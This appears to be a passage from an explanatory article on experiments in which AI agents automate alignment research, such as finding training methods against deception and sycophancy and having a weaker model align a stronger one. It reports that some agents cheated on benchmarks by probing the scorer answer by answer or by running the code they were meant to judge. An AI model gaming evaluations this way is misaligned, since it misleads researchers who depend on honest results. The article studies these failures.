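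The results on other tasks were mixed. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and found no significant improvement. Anthropic calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. The Sonnet 4 test was a single trial, so it is weak evidence about large models in general.

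The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct. Others ignored the teacher and, in the coding task, ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found. A seed AI that relied on agents like these to align its successor would need to detect the same behaviour.

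### Correcting a model's bad habits

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a broader task. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and seeking power. The models they trained had about 2 to 7 billion weights.

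Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They reviewed the literature, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. People chose the three to five benchmarks that defined success, banned the use of test data and of answers copied from stronger models, and rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

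A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.08 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, while the ordinary average is 0.29.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly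 150 attempts.

Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The results may differ because the April directions were vague and meant to keep the agents apart, whereas the human ideas were specific proposals. The August agents also used a newer model and began with a shared survey of earlier research.

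In another experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, which is closer to the problem a seed AI would face. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An automated audit tested the trained model for all ten behaviours. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

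This is a promising result for correcting behaviour that people already know how to measure. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the training method. People also supplied the goals, whereas Salib's AI would have to discover its own goals and pass them on. The study didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would have to in a system that kept redesigning itself.

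Many alignment problems have no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. An AI that wrongly believes it has solved alignment would end the pause Salib predicts and build the successor, whereas one that fails to find a solution can stop.
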